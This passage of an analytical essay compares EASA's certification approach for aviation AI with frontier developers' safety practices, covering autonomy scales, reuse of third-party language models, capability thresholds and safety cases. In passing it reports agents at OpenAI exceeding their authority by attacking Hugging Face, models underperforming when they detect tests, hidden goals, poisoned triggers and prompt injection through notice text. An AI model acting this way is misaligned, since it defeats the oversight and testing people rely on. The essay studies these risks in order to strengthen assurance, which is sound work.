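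Air taxis may fly without a pilot on board to approve a change of route. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that regulators should not only certify such systems but also define the authority under which they operate. Defining authority would be useful for agents too, but only if conventional software enforces the limits, since the OpenAI agents were already supposed to be isolated.

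The incident also exposes a weakness in Level 3A, where the person steps in after an alert. OpenAI had the power to stop the agents from attacking Hugging Face, but it could not use that power until it knew about the attack, and it identified the agents more than a week after the attack. The incident does not show how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use, because it was a single event in a test of hacking skills.

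### What EASA may ask at Level 3

EASA has only begun to describe what Level 3 would require. When it announced Proposed Issue 03, EASA said the draft explores operations in which the end user is either remotely present or absent.

Mefby reports that the draft describes two kinds of oversight. With remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring in place of a person. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Delegated oversight fits awkwardly because Article 14 refers to oversight by natural persons. EASA might argue that people still oversee the operation through a system they designed and tested, but this would stretch the ordinary meaning of oversight.

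Some coding agents already have something like delegated oversight. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic reported that the reviewer missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The reviewer may still be better than a user who approves nearly everything, but it is another Claude model, so its errors may not be independent of the agent's.

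In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said that Level 3B, which covers systems that nobody can override, would need "extremely powerful safety and security analyses" and an ethics-based assessment. He added that people must fully oversee the design phase at every level. For a frontier model, that phase would include the training stages that shape an agent's behaviour.

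The level also affects accountability. EASA considers the accountability rules unchanged at Levels 1 and 2, because the end user remains accountable, but says Level 3 will need special consideration. A programmer who approves hundreds of requests a day at Level 2 would therefore be accountable for decisions they had hardly examined.

Aviation has more time to settle these questions than frontier developers, since companies already use unattended agents for programming. EASA said in an earlier conference paper that it was aiming for Level 2 around 2035 and did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050.

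### A scale made for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington proposed a different scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They name five levels after the user's role:

- Operator: the user directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- Collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together, and either can take over.
- Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for expertise or preferences.
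- Approver: the agent works alone and asks only when it is stuck or reaches a kind of decision that the user must approve.
- Observer: the user can watch the agent and use an emergency stop.

Feng and colleagues' scale distinguishes more finely than EASA's between ways of working with an agent. An agent that asks only before it spends money and one that never asks anything could both be at Level 3 on EASA's scale, but on the other scale the first agent's user would be an approver and the second's an observer. Approval also has nearly opposite meanings on the two scales, which can make them confusing to compare. If a person approves every action, EASA places the system at 2A, where the person has full authority. Feng and colleagues' approver sees only a few decisions, and the agent has more autonomy only when the user is an observer.

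Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. They suggest measuring how much user help an agent needs to reach a required accuracy. They also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent may work in a given environment. An applicant to EASA would have to supply similar evidence, but EASA's level reflects how the designers divided the work between user and agent, so a poor agent and an excellent one can have the same level.

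Neither scale measures how far an agent's tools reach. An agent that can edit one folder and one that can change a company's payment system could both be at Level 3A. EASA would partly cover this difference by requiring the applicant to describe the allocation scheme in its concept of operations (CO-04), the document that sets out how people will use the system. That scheme is a short list for the landing system, but for an agent that can write and run its own programs, it would have to include anything a program on that computer could do.

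EASA's levels also leave out task length. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one step out of 1,000, and the mistakes are independent, a task of 20 steps has a 2 per cent chance of containing at least one, while a task of 1,000 steps has a 63 per cent chance. The agent may catch some of its own mistakes, but a person who checks only the final result has much more to find after the longer task.

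EASA's scale also describes one system working with its end users. An agent may give part of its task to other agents, which then take instructions from software instead of a person. An applicant could classify the whole group as one system, but the group may behave differently from any single agent in a test. The drone example assumes that an operator can end one flight while the others continue safely. Agents that share a model or read one another's messages can go wrong together, as about 700 of the 1,200 agents at OpenAI did. An applicant would therefore need to test groups as large as the ones it planned to run, and give the supervisor a way to stop all the agents at once.

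## Can a safety-critical system be approved when it is built on a third-party foundation model?

Regulators could approve a safety-critical system built on a third-party foundation model where a failure does limited harm, or where something other than the model catches the model's mistakes. EASA's objectives for applicants who reuse a model that another company trained suit a small vision network from a supplier with good records. But an applicant using a frontier model would lack most of the evidence about how it was trained, and could not switch off the abilities the product doesn't need.

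### EASA's objectives for off-the-shelf models

EASA classes ready-made models, including open-source ones, as commercial off-the-shelf (COTS). Before building on one, the applicant assesses the impact of reusing it (RU-01) by comparing its intended behaviour, ODD and performance with what the new product needs, and by checking its documentation, licence and assurance level. The applicant then confirms that the model's functions fit the requirements and architecture of the AI/ML constituent (RU-02), and prepares to deactivate the functions the product will not use (RU-03).

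EASA divides these models into two categories. The applicant must convert a category 1 model to run on its own hardware. A category 2 model comes already converted and verified on a target platform, for example as a software library.

For both category 1 and category 2 models, the applicant does the usual work on requirements and the ODD. It needs only a test set, so it doesn't have to divide data into three sets (DM-06), and it doesn't have to set targets for training (LM-02). For most objectives about the training itself (LM-03 to LM-08, and LM-11), it can rely on the supplier's documents, but if these are insufficient, the objectives apply in full. The applicant tests a category 1 model before and after conversion, and a category 2 model only after conversion.

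A model behind an online service fits neither category well. It resembles category 2 because the supplier has already converted it, but the supplier may run it on several kinds of processor and move customers between them.

### An example: summarising notices to pilots

Before a flight, pilots read notices, written in a compressed code, about closed runways, broken lights and restricted airspace. Suppose a small avionics company wants to summarise these notices with a language model that it licenses and runs on its own computers.

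The task takes more than rewording. *Knots* (2025), a set of notices annotated by experts, includes the example "RWY 09L degraded 300M". A program can copy those words without recognizing, as an expert would, that they refer to the runway's basic approach lighting. *NOTAM-Evolve* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of reasoning that a reader needs: linking the notice to current data about the airport, and applying aviation rules to work out what it means for the flight. The company would have to supply the airport data with each request, because runways get renumbered and lights get replaced after a model's training ends.

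Overlooking one line in a document can matter a great deal. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway where airliners were waiting and passed low over them before climbing away. A notice that the parallel runway was closed was on page 8 of the crew's 27 pages of papers.

| Objectives | What the company can show | What only the supplier knows | What nobody can show today |
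|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD (DA-02 to DA-10, RU-01, RU-02) | Which notices the program handles, and what a summary must include | Which uses the supplier had in mind and tested | Every condition in which the model works |
| Data (DM-01 to DM-05, DM-07) | A test set of notices with experts' answers | What was in the training corpus | That the corpus was complete for this use |
| Training (LM-03 to LM-08, LM-11) | A generalisation bound from its own test set | Training curves, tools, settings and failed runs | How a repeated pretraining run would differ in rare cases |
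| Testing (LM-09, LM-10, LM-12 to LM-15) | How often summaries omit a closure | Results of the supplier's own tests | That no unusual wording causes a failure |
| Implementation (IMP-01 to IMP-11) | Performance on its own hardware | Conversions made before delivery | Equal behaviour on every possible notice |
| Unused functions (RU-03) | That other software blocks certain outputs | Which abilities the supplier trained for | That the unused abilities have gone from the weights |

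Testing is easier here than for most uses of a language model because authorities issue new notices every day. Those written after the weights arrive cannot be in the training data, although many will repeat old wording. Ruling out an omission rate above 1 in 1,000 would require 3,000 closure notices, which would take experts 250 hours if they needed five minutes to write the correct answer for each.

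The training objectives are the hardest to meet. If the supplier's documents are inadequate and EASA applies these objectives in full, the company could produce its own generalisation bound, but it could not report the training curves of a run it never saw or repeat the run to measure stability. EASA allows applicants to reconstruct missing records by reverse engineering when a component needs a higher assurance level than before. The company might work out the model's architecture this way, but not the contents of its training corpus.

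### Deactivating functions inside one set of weights

RU-03 follows a familiar practice in avionics. If a radio contains code for a feature that a particular aircraft doesn't have, engineers can leave the code in place and show that nothing in operation can start it. The same is possible with some neural networks. For example, if a vision network has one output layer for runways and another for vehicles, engineers could delete the vehicle layer.

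A language model uses largely the same weights to summarise a notice, write a poem and give medical advice, so engineers have no separate part to delete for each function they don't need. They can instead restrict the output. For example, if the program must fill in a form with a runway, its status and the times, ordinary software can set the probability of every token that would make the form invalid to zero at each step. If the form allows only "open", "closed" or "restricted" as the status, the model can write only one of those.

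This comes close to the conventional meaning of deactivation, because deactivated code also remains in the product. But some abilities that the company doesn't want still affect how the model fills in the form. The model can follow instructions, but it can't reliably distinguish the developer's instructions from other text. If a notice told pilots to disregard a faulty indicator, the model should report this, but it might treat the text as an instruction and disregard the notice. An attacker who could insert text into a notice could exploit the same weakness. The company cannot remove the ability to follow instructions, because the model needs it to produce the summary.

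Further training may not delete a model's knowledge of a particular subject. As an earlier section described, rounding a model's weights can restore text that researchers had trained it to forget. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the removed facts, which restored 88 per cent of the original accuracy on facts that were not in the retraining data. Unlearning had mostly made the information harder to reach, so a regulator could not treat it as deleted.

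The supplier has a better option, which is to filter unwanted subjects out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with text related to biological weapons, and their models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, resisted 10,000 steps of later training on such text. The models could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt, however, and filtering can remove knowledge of a subject but not general abilities such as following instructions. Because the supplier has to filter the data before pretraining, one avionics customer is unlikely to get a model filtered to its needs.

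### Adapting the model

Prompting alone may not make a general model good enough. Liu and colleagues developed a method for a language model to improve its own interpretation of notices, which raised its accuracy by 30.4 percentage points over the original model.

EASA calls adapting a trained model to a new task "transfer learning" and describes it for supervised learning. As with an off-the-shelf model, the applicant analyses the original model's functions and deactivates the unused ones. But the applicant must also meet nearly all the data objectives and all of LM-01 to LM-15, including those that an applicant using an off-the-shelf model can skip or satisfy with the supplier's documents.

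EASA doesn't specify whether LM-07, on reproducibility, covers only fine-tuning or the original training as well. If it covers only fine-tuning, a company could comply by fine-tuning the model five times on altered data and comparing the results. But all five versions would start from the same weights, so a fault in those weights, such as a response to a poisoned trigger phrase, would probably appear in all of them. If LM-07 also covers the original training, few companies could use a frontier model, because they would need to repeat its pretraining.

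EASA seems to have had the narrow reading in mind, because its explanation describes early layers that detect edges and colours, which developers usually freeze while training the final layers on the new task. Edge detection is useful for almost any image and hard to get dangerously wrong. The reused part of a language model contains far more, including anything it learned about aviation from out-of-date web pages.

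The rules also give applicants an incentive to avoid training. If the company put 20 example notices into the prompt, the model would count as off-the-shelf, but if it fine-tuned the model on those notices, the full list of learning objectives would apply, even if both versions behaved almost identically.

In *Whisper-ATC* (2024), van Doorn, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper, an openly available speech model from OpenAI, on air traffic controllers' speech. The fine-tuned model got 1.17 per cent of words wrong on recordings from simulations and 13.5 per cent wrong on real radio traffic. The MLEAP project's target was a 10 per cent error rate, so whether the model passed would depend on the test data.

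### What suppliers have to disclose

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand their capabilities and limits. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes the intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and the type and origin of the training data. Providers may protect trade secrets.

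These documents would help with RU-01 and the model description, but the list doesn't include training curves, repeated runs or details of the training tools. The Act requires a fuller account of the training process, which providers give to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, so a regulator could know more about the model than the applicant who has to justify using it.

Providers that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, commit to filling in a standard documentation form and answering downstream companies' requests for further information, normally within 14 days. They also agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years, but an aircraft type may fly for several decades.

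Providers that publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence do not have to provide documentation to downstream companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. An applicant who wants to hold the weights may therefore be entitled to less documentation than one who pays for an online service.

Article 25 of the Act goes further by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. Standard Intelligence, an unsigned compliance guide, points out that model providers control this information and have commercial reasons to withhold it. Aviation applicants may also be unable to rely on Article 25, because EASA says its proposed rules respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, and Article 25 is in Section 3.

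Companies that build on a third-party foundation model could still get information about it by contract. Airbus's 2026 agreement with the French company Mistral AI gave it direct access to Mistral's researchers and some influence over future products, according to Bug.hr's *Airbus integrira napredne AI modele Mistrala u sve segmente poslovanja*. Airbus can also run the models on its own networks. A small avionics company would have much less bargaining power.

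Suppliers could make some evidence easier to reuse without revealing their training methods. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) describes how the draft industry standard separates the model description from training details such as the loss function. An applicant with a precise enough description can check that its own implementation performs the same calculations. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes an "Assurance Profile" for machine-learning systems, modelled on a nutrition label. This would make models easier to compare, but an applicant would still need the evidence behind each number.

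### When the supplier changes or retires the model

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Sixty days is probably too little time to get a new approval for an aircraft system.

EASA sets out which objectives apply again when an approved model is used in a new place, for a new function, with new development tools or on a new platform. None of these cases covers a supplier replacing the model with a different one. The applicant would presumably have to start again from RU-01. It could keep its requirements and labelled notices, so testing one replacement would take fairly little work, but choosing between several would require new notices.

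A company that holds a model's weights can keep using the model after the supplier stops supporting it, but it must then find and fix problems without help. EASA lists open problem reports among the challenges of reuse. A contract could require the supplier to keep reporting newly discovered faults, but with open weights there may be no one with that duty.

### Checking every output

Qualifying a tool means giving evidence that it is reliable enough for a particular job. EASA suggests that fully checked tools may not need qualification, but this covers only tools used by approved organisations, such as an aircraft manufacturer or a maintenance company, so it would not exempt a summariser installed in the cockpit.

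Aviation software already follows a similar rule. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard demands. The requirements are strictest for tools that could put an error into the flight software. An assistant that wrote Level C code that nobody verified would need tool qualification level 3, on a scale from 1 (strictest) to 5. An assistant that could only miss errors would need level 5. Qualification requires stated requirements for the tool and tests against them, so the difficulty of specifying a language model applies here too.

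Checking is a good alternative only when it takes less work than doing the task. An engineer can check a drafted procedure against the manual faster than they could write it, but a pilot who has to read every notice to check a summary saves no work.

The company could change the task so that ordinary software can check the model's output. The model might only put the notices in order of importance, and a short conventional program would confirm that each original notice appears exactly once. The worst possible failure would then be a wrong ordering, though a tired pilot may stop reading after the first ten notices and miss an important one.

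Most current projects are on the ground, where people can check the output. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) reports that an Airbus specialist named documentation and pilot assistance as initial uses. Bug.hr reports that Airbus plans to automate technical documentation and support engineers during development, testing and certification. The company will also research running AI models on aircraft, for tasks like recognising objects.

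Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have designed a language-model framework to help certify new kinds of aircraft propulsion. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) explains that engineers now trace requirements through vast sets of regulations largely by hand. An engineer can quickly check a wrong reference, but would have to search the regulations again to notice a missing requirement. AVweb reported that developers demonstrated AI systems for cockpit, safety and certification work in Cologne in September 2026, but did not specify whether the systems used language models.

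### Monitors and fallbacks

The company could add a conventional monitor to a cockpit summariser. International notices carry a five-letter code, such as QMRLC for a closed runway. The monitor could look for QMRLC, check that the summary mentions each closure, and show the pilot the original notice if the summary omits one. It would miss miscoded closures and conditions written only in plain text, such as an exemption for light aircraft.

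Christensen, Stefani and colleagues analysed a more complete form of protection in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They trained small neural networks to reproduce large tables of collision avoidance advice, then compared the networks with the tables at every point and stored the correct answer wherever they disagreed. The software checks this store first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The best networks got at least 97 per cent of the points right, and the store corrected the rest. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table.

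The source of the network hardly matters in this design, because a poor network only makes the store larger. The guarantee would be just as strong if the supplier disclosed nothing about how it trained the network. However, the guarantee holds only at the points compared, and the method needs a correct answer for each one. Notices of 200 characters from an alphabet of 40 could take about 10^320 forms, and no table lists the correct summary for each.

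A monitor does not by itself lower the assurance level EASA sets for the model, so the company would still have to meet the reuse objectives.

### Keeping criticality low

The company's remaining option is to use the model only where its failure would matter little. This fits Proposed Issue 03, in which EASA is reportedly willing to accept off-the-shelf language models under strict limits. If pilots still had to read every notice and used the summary only for convenience, the company could argue for Level D. If the summary replaced the notices, the company would have to show that other safeguards, such as airport broadcasts, would warn the crew of a closure. In San Francisco, the recorded airport information also mentioned the closed runway, so an assessor should not give such safeguards much credit without evidence.

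### The approach in road vehicles

Carmakers buy many components from suppliers who don't know which vehicle will use them. The automotive functional safety standard, ISO 26262, therefore allows a supplier to develop a component for assumed requirements and an assumed use. The supplier records these assumptions with its evidence, and the carmaker checks whether they hold in its vehicle. If they don't, the carmaker or the supplier has to analyse the difference and make changes.

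A model supplier could produce evidence for a few narrow tasks. It might assume that a customer will use the model to extract runway closures from English notices of up to 2,000 characters, then test it on this task and publish the error rate. Customers could rely on the evidence within those limits, and the supplier would have to test each new version before replacing the old one. This would cover far fewer tasks than customers use the model for, but it would give the supplier a reason to produce evidence that nobody currently has.

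The standard for cars also treats tools much as EASA proposes. Engineers consider whether a tool's error could affect safety and how likely they are to prevent or detect it. If their confidence is high, the tool needs no qualification. The rules for AI are still developing. Workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety applications, list ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, and a draft of ISO 22440 with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

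Linux is itself a general-purpose product that thousands of people wrote without a particular car or aircraft in mind. An engineer can read its source code, leave out the drivers a product doesn't need and test what remains. With a language model, an engineer can at best obtain the weights, which can't be read or separated in this way.

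## What do frontier developers use instead, and could the two be combined?

Frontier developers mostly test models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Some have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The W-shaped process would produce evidence that fits in a safety case and strengthens parts of it, but the process doesn't cover the weakest parts of the argument for a frontier model.

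### Capability thresholds

METR introduced frontier safety policies in 2023. A company with such a policy decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, tests its models for them, and commits to safeguards for models that have them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development too.

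OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, whereas EASA's assurance levels depend on how much harm a failure would do. OpenAI's thresholds determine how strong a model's safeguards must be. A model below High triggers none of these safeguards, even if its developers assembled the training data carelessly.

The thresholds have affected model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence in August that Astra, then unreleased, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), which also reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

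Companies still choose their own thresholds and measurements. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that one proposed measure is perplexity, calculated from the next-token loss as e^loss.

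Perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Suppose one company's software splits a text into 1,000 tokens and its model has an average loss of 2.0 per token, while another's splits it into 1,250 tokens and its model has an average loss of 1.6. Both models give the whole text the same probability, but their perplexities are 7.4 and 5.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would still need to agree on a text that neither had trained on. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

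### What a system card shows

Companies publish most of their test results in system cards. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers ordinary benchmarks, attempts to provoke harmful answers, tests for deception and sabotage, and tests of the abilities named in Anthropic's safety policy.

One threshold in that policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automatic tests, so they could no longer rule out that it had this ability. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic also disclosed that its engineers had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, and that a misaligned model could exploit this. An EASA applicant would have to justify relying on a tool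 in this way.

The table compares the evidence in the framework and the card with the phases of the W. Developers may hold more evidence privately.

| Phase of the W | Published evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Thresholds for dangerous abilities, rules on use | The conditions in which the model should work |
| Data management | Broad categories of sources | Data quality requirements and results of checks |
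| Learning process management and training | The general training methods | Targets set in advance, training curves, repeated runs |
| Learning process verification | Extensive tests, some by outsiders | Requirements to trace the tests to, generalisation bounds |
| Implementation | Tests of one or more versions of the model | Tests on each kind of server that customers use |
| Verification of verification | Comments on tests that have become too easy | A measure of how much the tests covered |

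Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues for a conclusion. In a pilot report in October 2025, it argued that the risk of its deployed models causing a catastrophe through sabotage was very low. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but disputed parts of the reasoning. One advantage of safety cases is that they set out the developer's reasoning, which reviewers need in order to assess it.

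### Safety cases

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model does not help amateurs to make biological weapons", and divides it into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope specifies which version and use of the system the case covers.

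In the W-shaped process, the applicant organises evidence by phase. A company could complete every phase without anyone explaining why the evidence adds up to a safe system, because EASA made that judgement when it chose the objectives. A company writing a safety case has to give that explanation, but it can choose evidence that supports a conclusion it has already reached.

In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They had left 40 per cent of the hazards open, and nobody had made sure those hazards were dealt with.

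### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because unexpected behaviour at each new level of ability makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

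The guidelines say a case should cover three technical areas, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

- Alignment training: people and AI agents look for faults in the training data, tasks and scoring, and track whether the model recognises tests.
- Containment: engineers isolate the model, attack their own defences to find gaps, and store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
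- Monitoring: software watches for misbehaviour and automatically pauses a run if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

A colleague then writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run. The dissent might have helped with the Nimrod, because someone would have had the job of doubting that the aircraft was safe. The vetoes may add less protection than they seem to, because reviewers who read the same document under the same commercial pressure will often miss the same flaws.

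These guidelines fill some of the gaps in the table. Reviewing training tasks and scoring rules is similar to the separate checks an applicant would need for reinforcement learning, and unalterable records help with traceability. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They give advice on building a case but don't provide a worked case for a particular model, and 卜's account mentions no figure for acceptable risk. OpenAI was still writing the full framework.

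The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought fully implementing the list would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about the reliance on listing risks, which has the same weakness as a list of prohibitions. He also wanted attempts at misbehaviour to count as incidents even when safeguards stopped them.

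OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's behaviour.

### Proposals for joining the two

Researchers at the University of York have worked on this longest. Their method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, AMLAS (2021), has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. These closely match the steps of the W, but at each stage engineers also fill in part of a safety argument. At the data stage, for example, they must argue that the data set is good enough for the safety requirements, and link that argument to the test results.

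*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York, extended this work to general-purpose models. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The paper puts the argument about the model inside a larger one about the whole system, its setting and the people it affects. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, also at York, argues that the foundations of frontier AI safety cases need rethinking. Their definition covers safety only in a given context, which again raises the problem of stating what a general assistant is for.

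The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators have started instead from dangerous abilities. In 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm through hacking. They break possible attacks into tasks, test the model on them, and argue that a model that fails the tasks cannot carry out the attacks. This argument no longer works once a model has the ability, as OpenAI feared was the case with Astra.

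A developer then has to argue that its safeguards would hold. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for an agent that could try to steal data. A red team has the agent attempt the theft while the safeguards are running. The case depends on the red team eliciting the agent's best attempt, on the safeguards working as well in deployment as in the test, and on a cautious extrapolation from the results. The W's implementation phase could provide evidence for the second condition. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), a project with the Institute and others, considers similar arguments for models that hide their goals and concludes that many of the necessary assumptions did not yet hold.

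In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked for decades on software for critical systems, support assurance cases. But they worry that AI developers draw the boundaries of the system too narrowly, do not explain which risks are tolerable, and lack theories that would justify predictions from tests. They also warn that methods for everyday software don't scale to critical systems, which need confidence orders of magnitude higher.

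Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to rely on the model less. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) explains that engineers normally need a nearly complete understanding of a critical component. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for AI, so they recommend surrounding the model with simpler components that engineers can assure. Their *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) asks for a focus on "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". This approach suits a product with a defined job better than a general assistant, whose filters are usually learned models themselves.

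EASA's process and assurance cases are already compatible in aviation. Werner and colleagues regard meeting EASA's objectives as a prerequisite for an assurance case, and say that the subset of objectives their method covers would not be enough for a complete case.

### A sketch of a combined case

Suppose a developer claims that its model would not enable an amateur to break into a well-defended company network. Four things have to be true for that claim to hold. The confidence figures here are invented.

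| What has to be true | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks cover the steps of a real attack | Review by security experts | 90% |
| The tests recognise every correct solution | Checks of the scoring, as for labels under DM-07 | 95% |
| Customers use the same model and harness that the testers used | Configuration records (CM-01) and tests on each kind of server (IMP-08) | 95% |
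| The testers got the best performance the model can give | Expert prompting, several harnesses, further training | 80% |

If the doubts are independent, the developer can be 65 per cent confident that all four are true. Otherwise, the figure lies between 60 per cent, when the doubts never overlap, and 80 per cent, when they overlap as much as possible.

The W-shaped process supplies the evidence for the second and third rows. If good records raised confidence in both from 95 to 99 per cent, the lower limit on overall confidence would rise from 60 to 68 per cent. EASA has no objective for the doubt in the last row, which is that a model may underperform when it detects a test, or that someone may find a better way to prompt it after release. Halving that doubt would raise the lower limit from 60 to 70 per cent, more than both of the other improvements combined.

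Some W evidence also matters less here than it would for a runway detector. If test tasks had leaked into the training data, the model would look more dangerous than it is, so the developer would err on the side of caution.

### Whether process evidence is worth its cost

The best argument for process assurance is that frontier developers make careless errors. Anthropic reported in 2025 that early versions of Claude Opus 4 followed harmful instructions in the system prompt too readily, partly because someone had accidentally left out a fine-tuning data set meant to prevent this. A routine comparison of the training plan with the data used would have found the omission. But Anthropic noticed the problem by testing the model's behaviour, which shows that good tests can catch some of the same errors.

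Records also help after something has gone wrong. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a traceable pipeline lets engineers and auditors find the root cause of an anomaly. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on aviation software, nuclear energy and other fields to argue that frontier developers should keep safety documentation, partly so that others can verify safety claims and establish who is liable for harm.

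Process evidence can also make test results count for more. Suppose engineers believe with probability p that a component has no faults of some kind, and that if it has one, it fails at an unknown rate q per trial. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the next one fails is

(1 − p)q(1 − q)^n / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n]

Engineers don't know q, but they can calculate the worst case. After a million clean trials, the chance that the next trial fails is at most 1.1 in a million if p is 10 per cent, 0.28 in a million if p is 50 per cent, and 0.04 in a million if p is 90 per cent. Careful development that justified raising p from 10 to 90 per cent would reduce the worst case by a factor of 28 without more tests. This helps to explain why aviation combines process with testing.

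The calculation depends on the component possibly having no faults. This is plausible for the altitude alerter, or for a program that keeps an agent off the internet. Nobody believes a frontier model is free of mistakes, so p is close to zero for the model as a whole, and process evidence adds almost no support this way. It could still support narrow claims, such as that the deployed weights are the ones the testers used.

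Following a process can also give people more confidence than the evidence supports. Flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The software largely did what its requirements specified, but those requirements allowed a single faulty sensor to make it push the nose down repeatedly. A complete set of W documents for a frontier model could also create false confidence, because reviewers might take thousands of pages about data and training as proof that someone understood what the model would do.

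David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who helped draft its Preparedness Framework, argues that frontier companies should work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he thinks the problem is their culture more than specific rules. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

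The parts of the W that take few resources compared with training a frontier model seem clearly worth adopting. These are version control of data and instructions, comparisons of each run with its plan, and tests on every kind of server. The case for labelling requirements, completeness arguments and generalisation bounds is much weaker, since for a general model they take a lot of work and provide little evidence about the harms that worry people most.

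### Who checks the evidence

In aviation, independent checking usually starts inside the company. DO-178C requires independent verification for 30 of its 71 objectives at Level A, 5 of 62 at Level C and 2 of 26 at Level D. The verifier can be a colleague, as long as they didn't do the work themselves. The regulator then examines the evidence and can refuse approval. This arrangement can fail too, as it did with the 737 MAX, where the FAA had delegated much of its work to Boeing's own employees.

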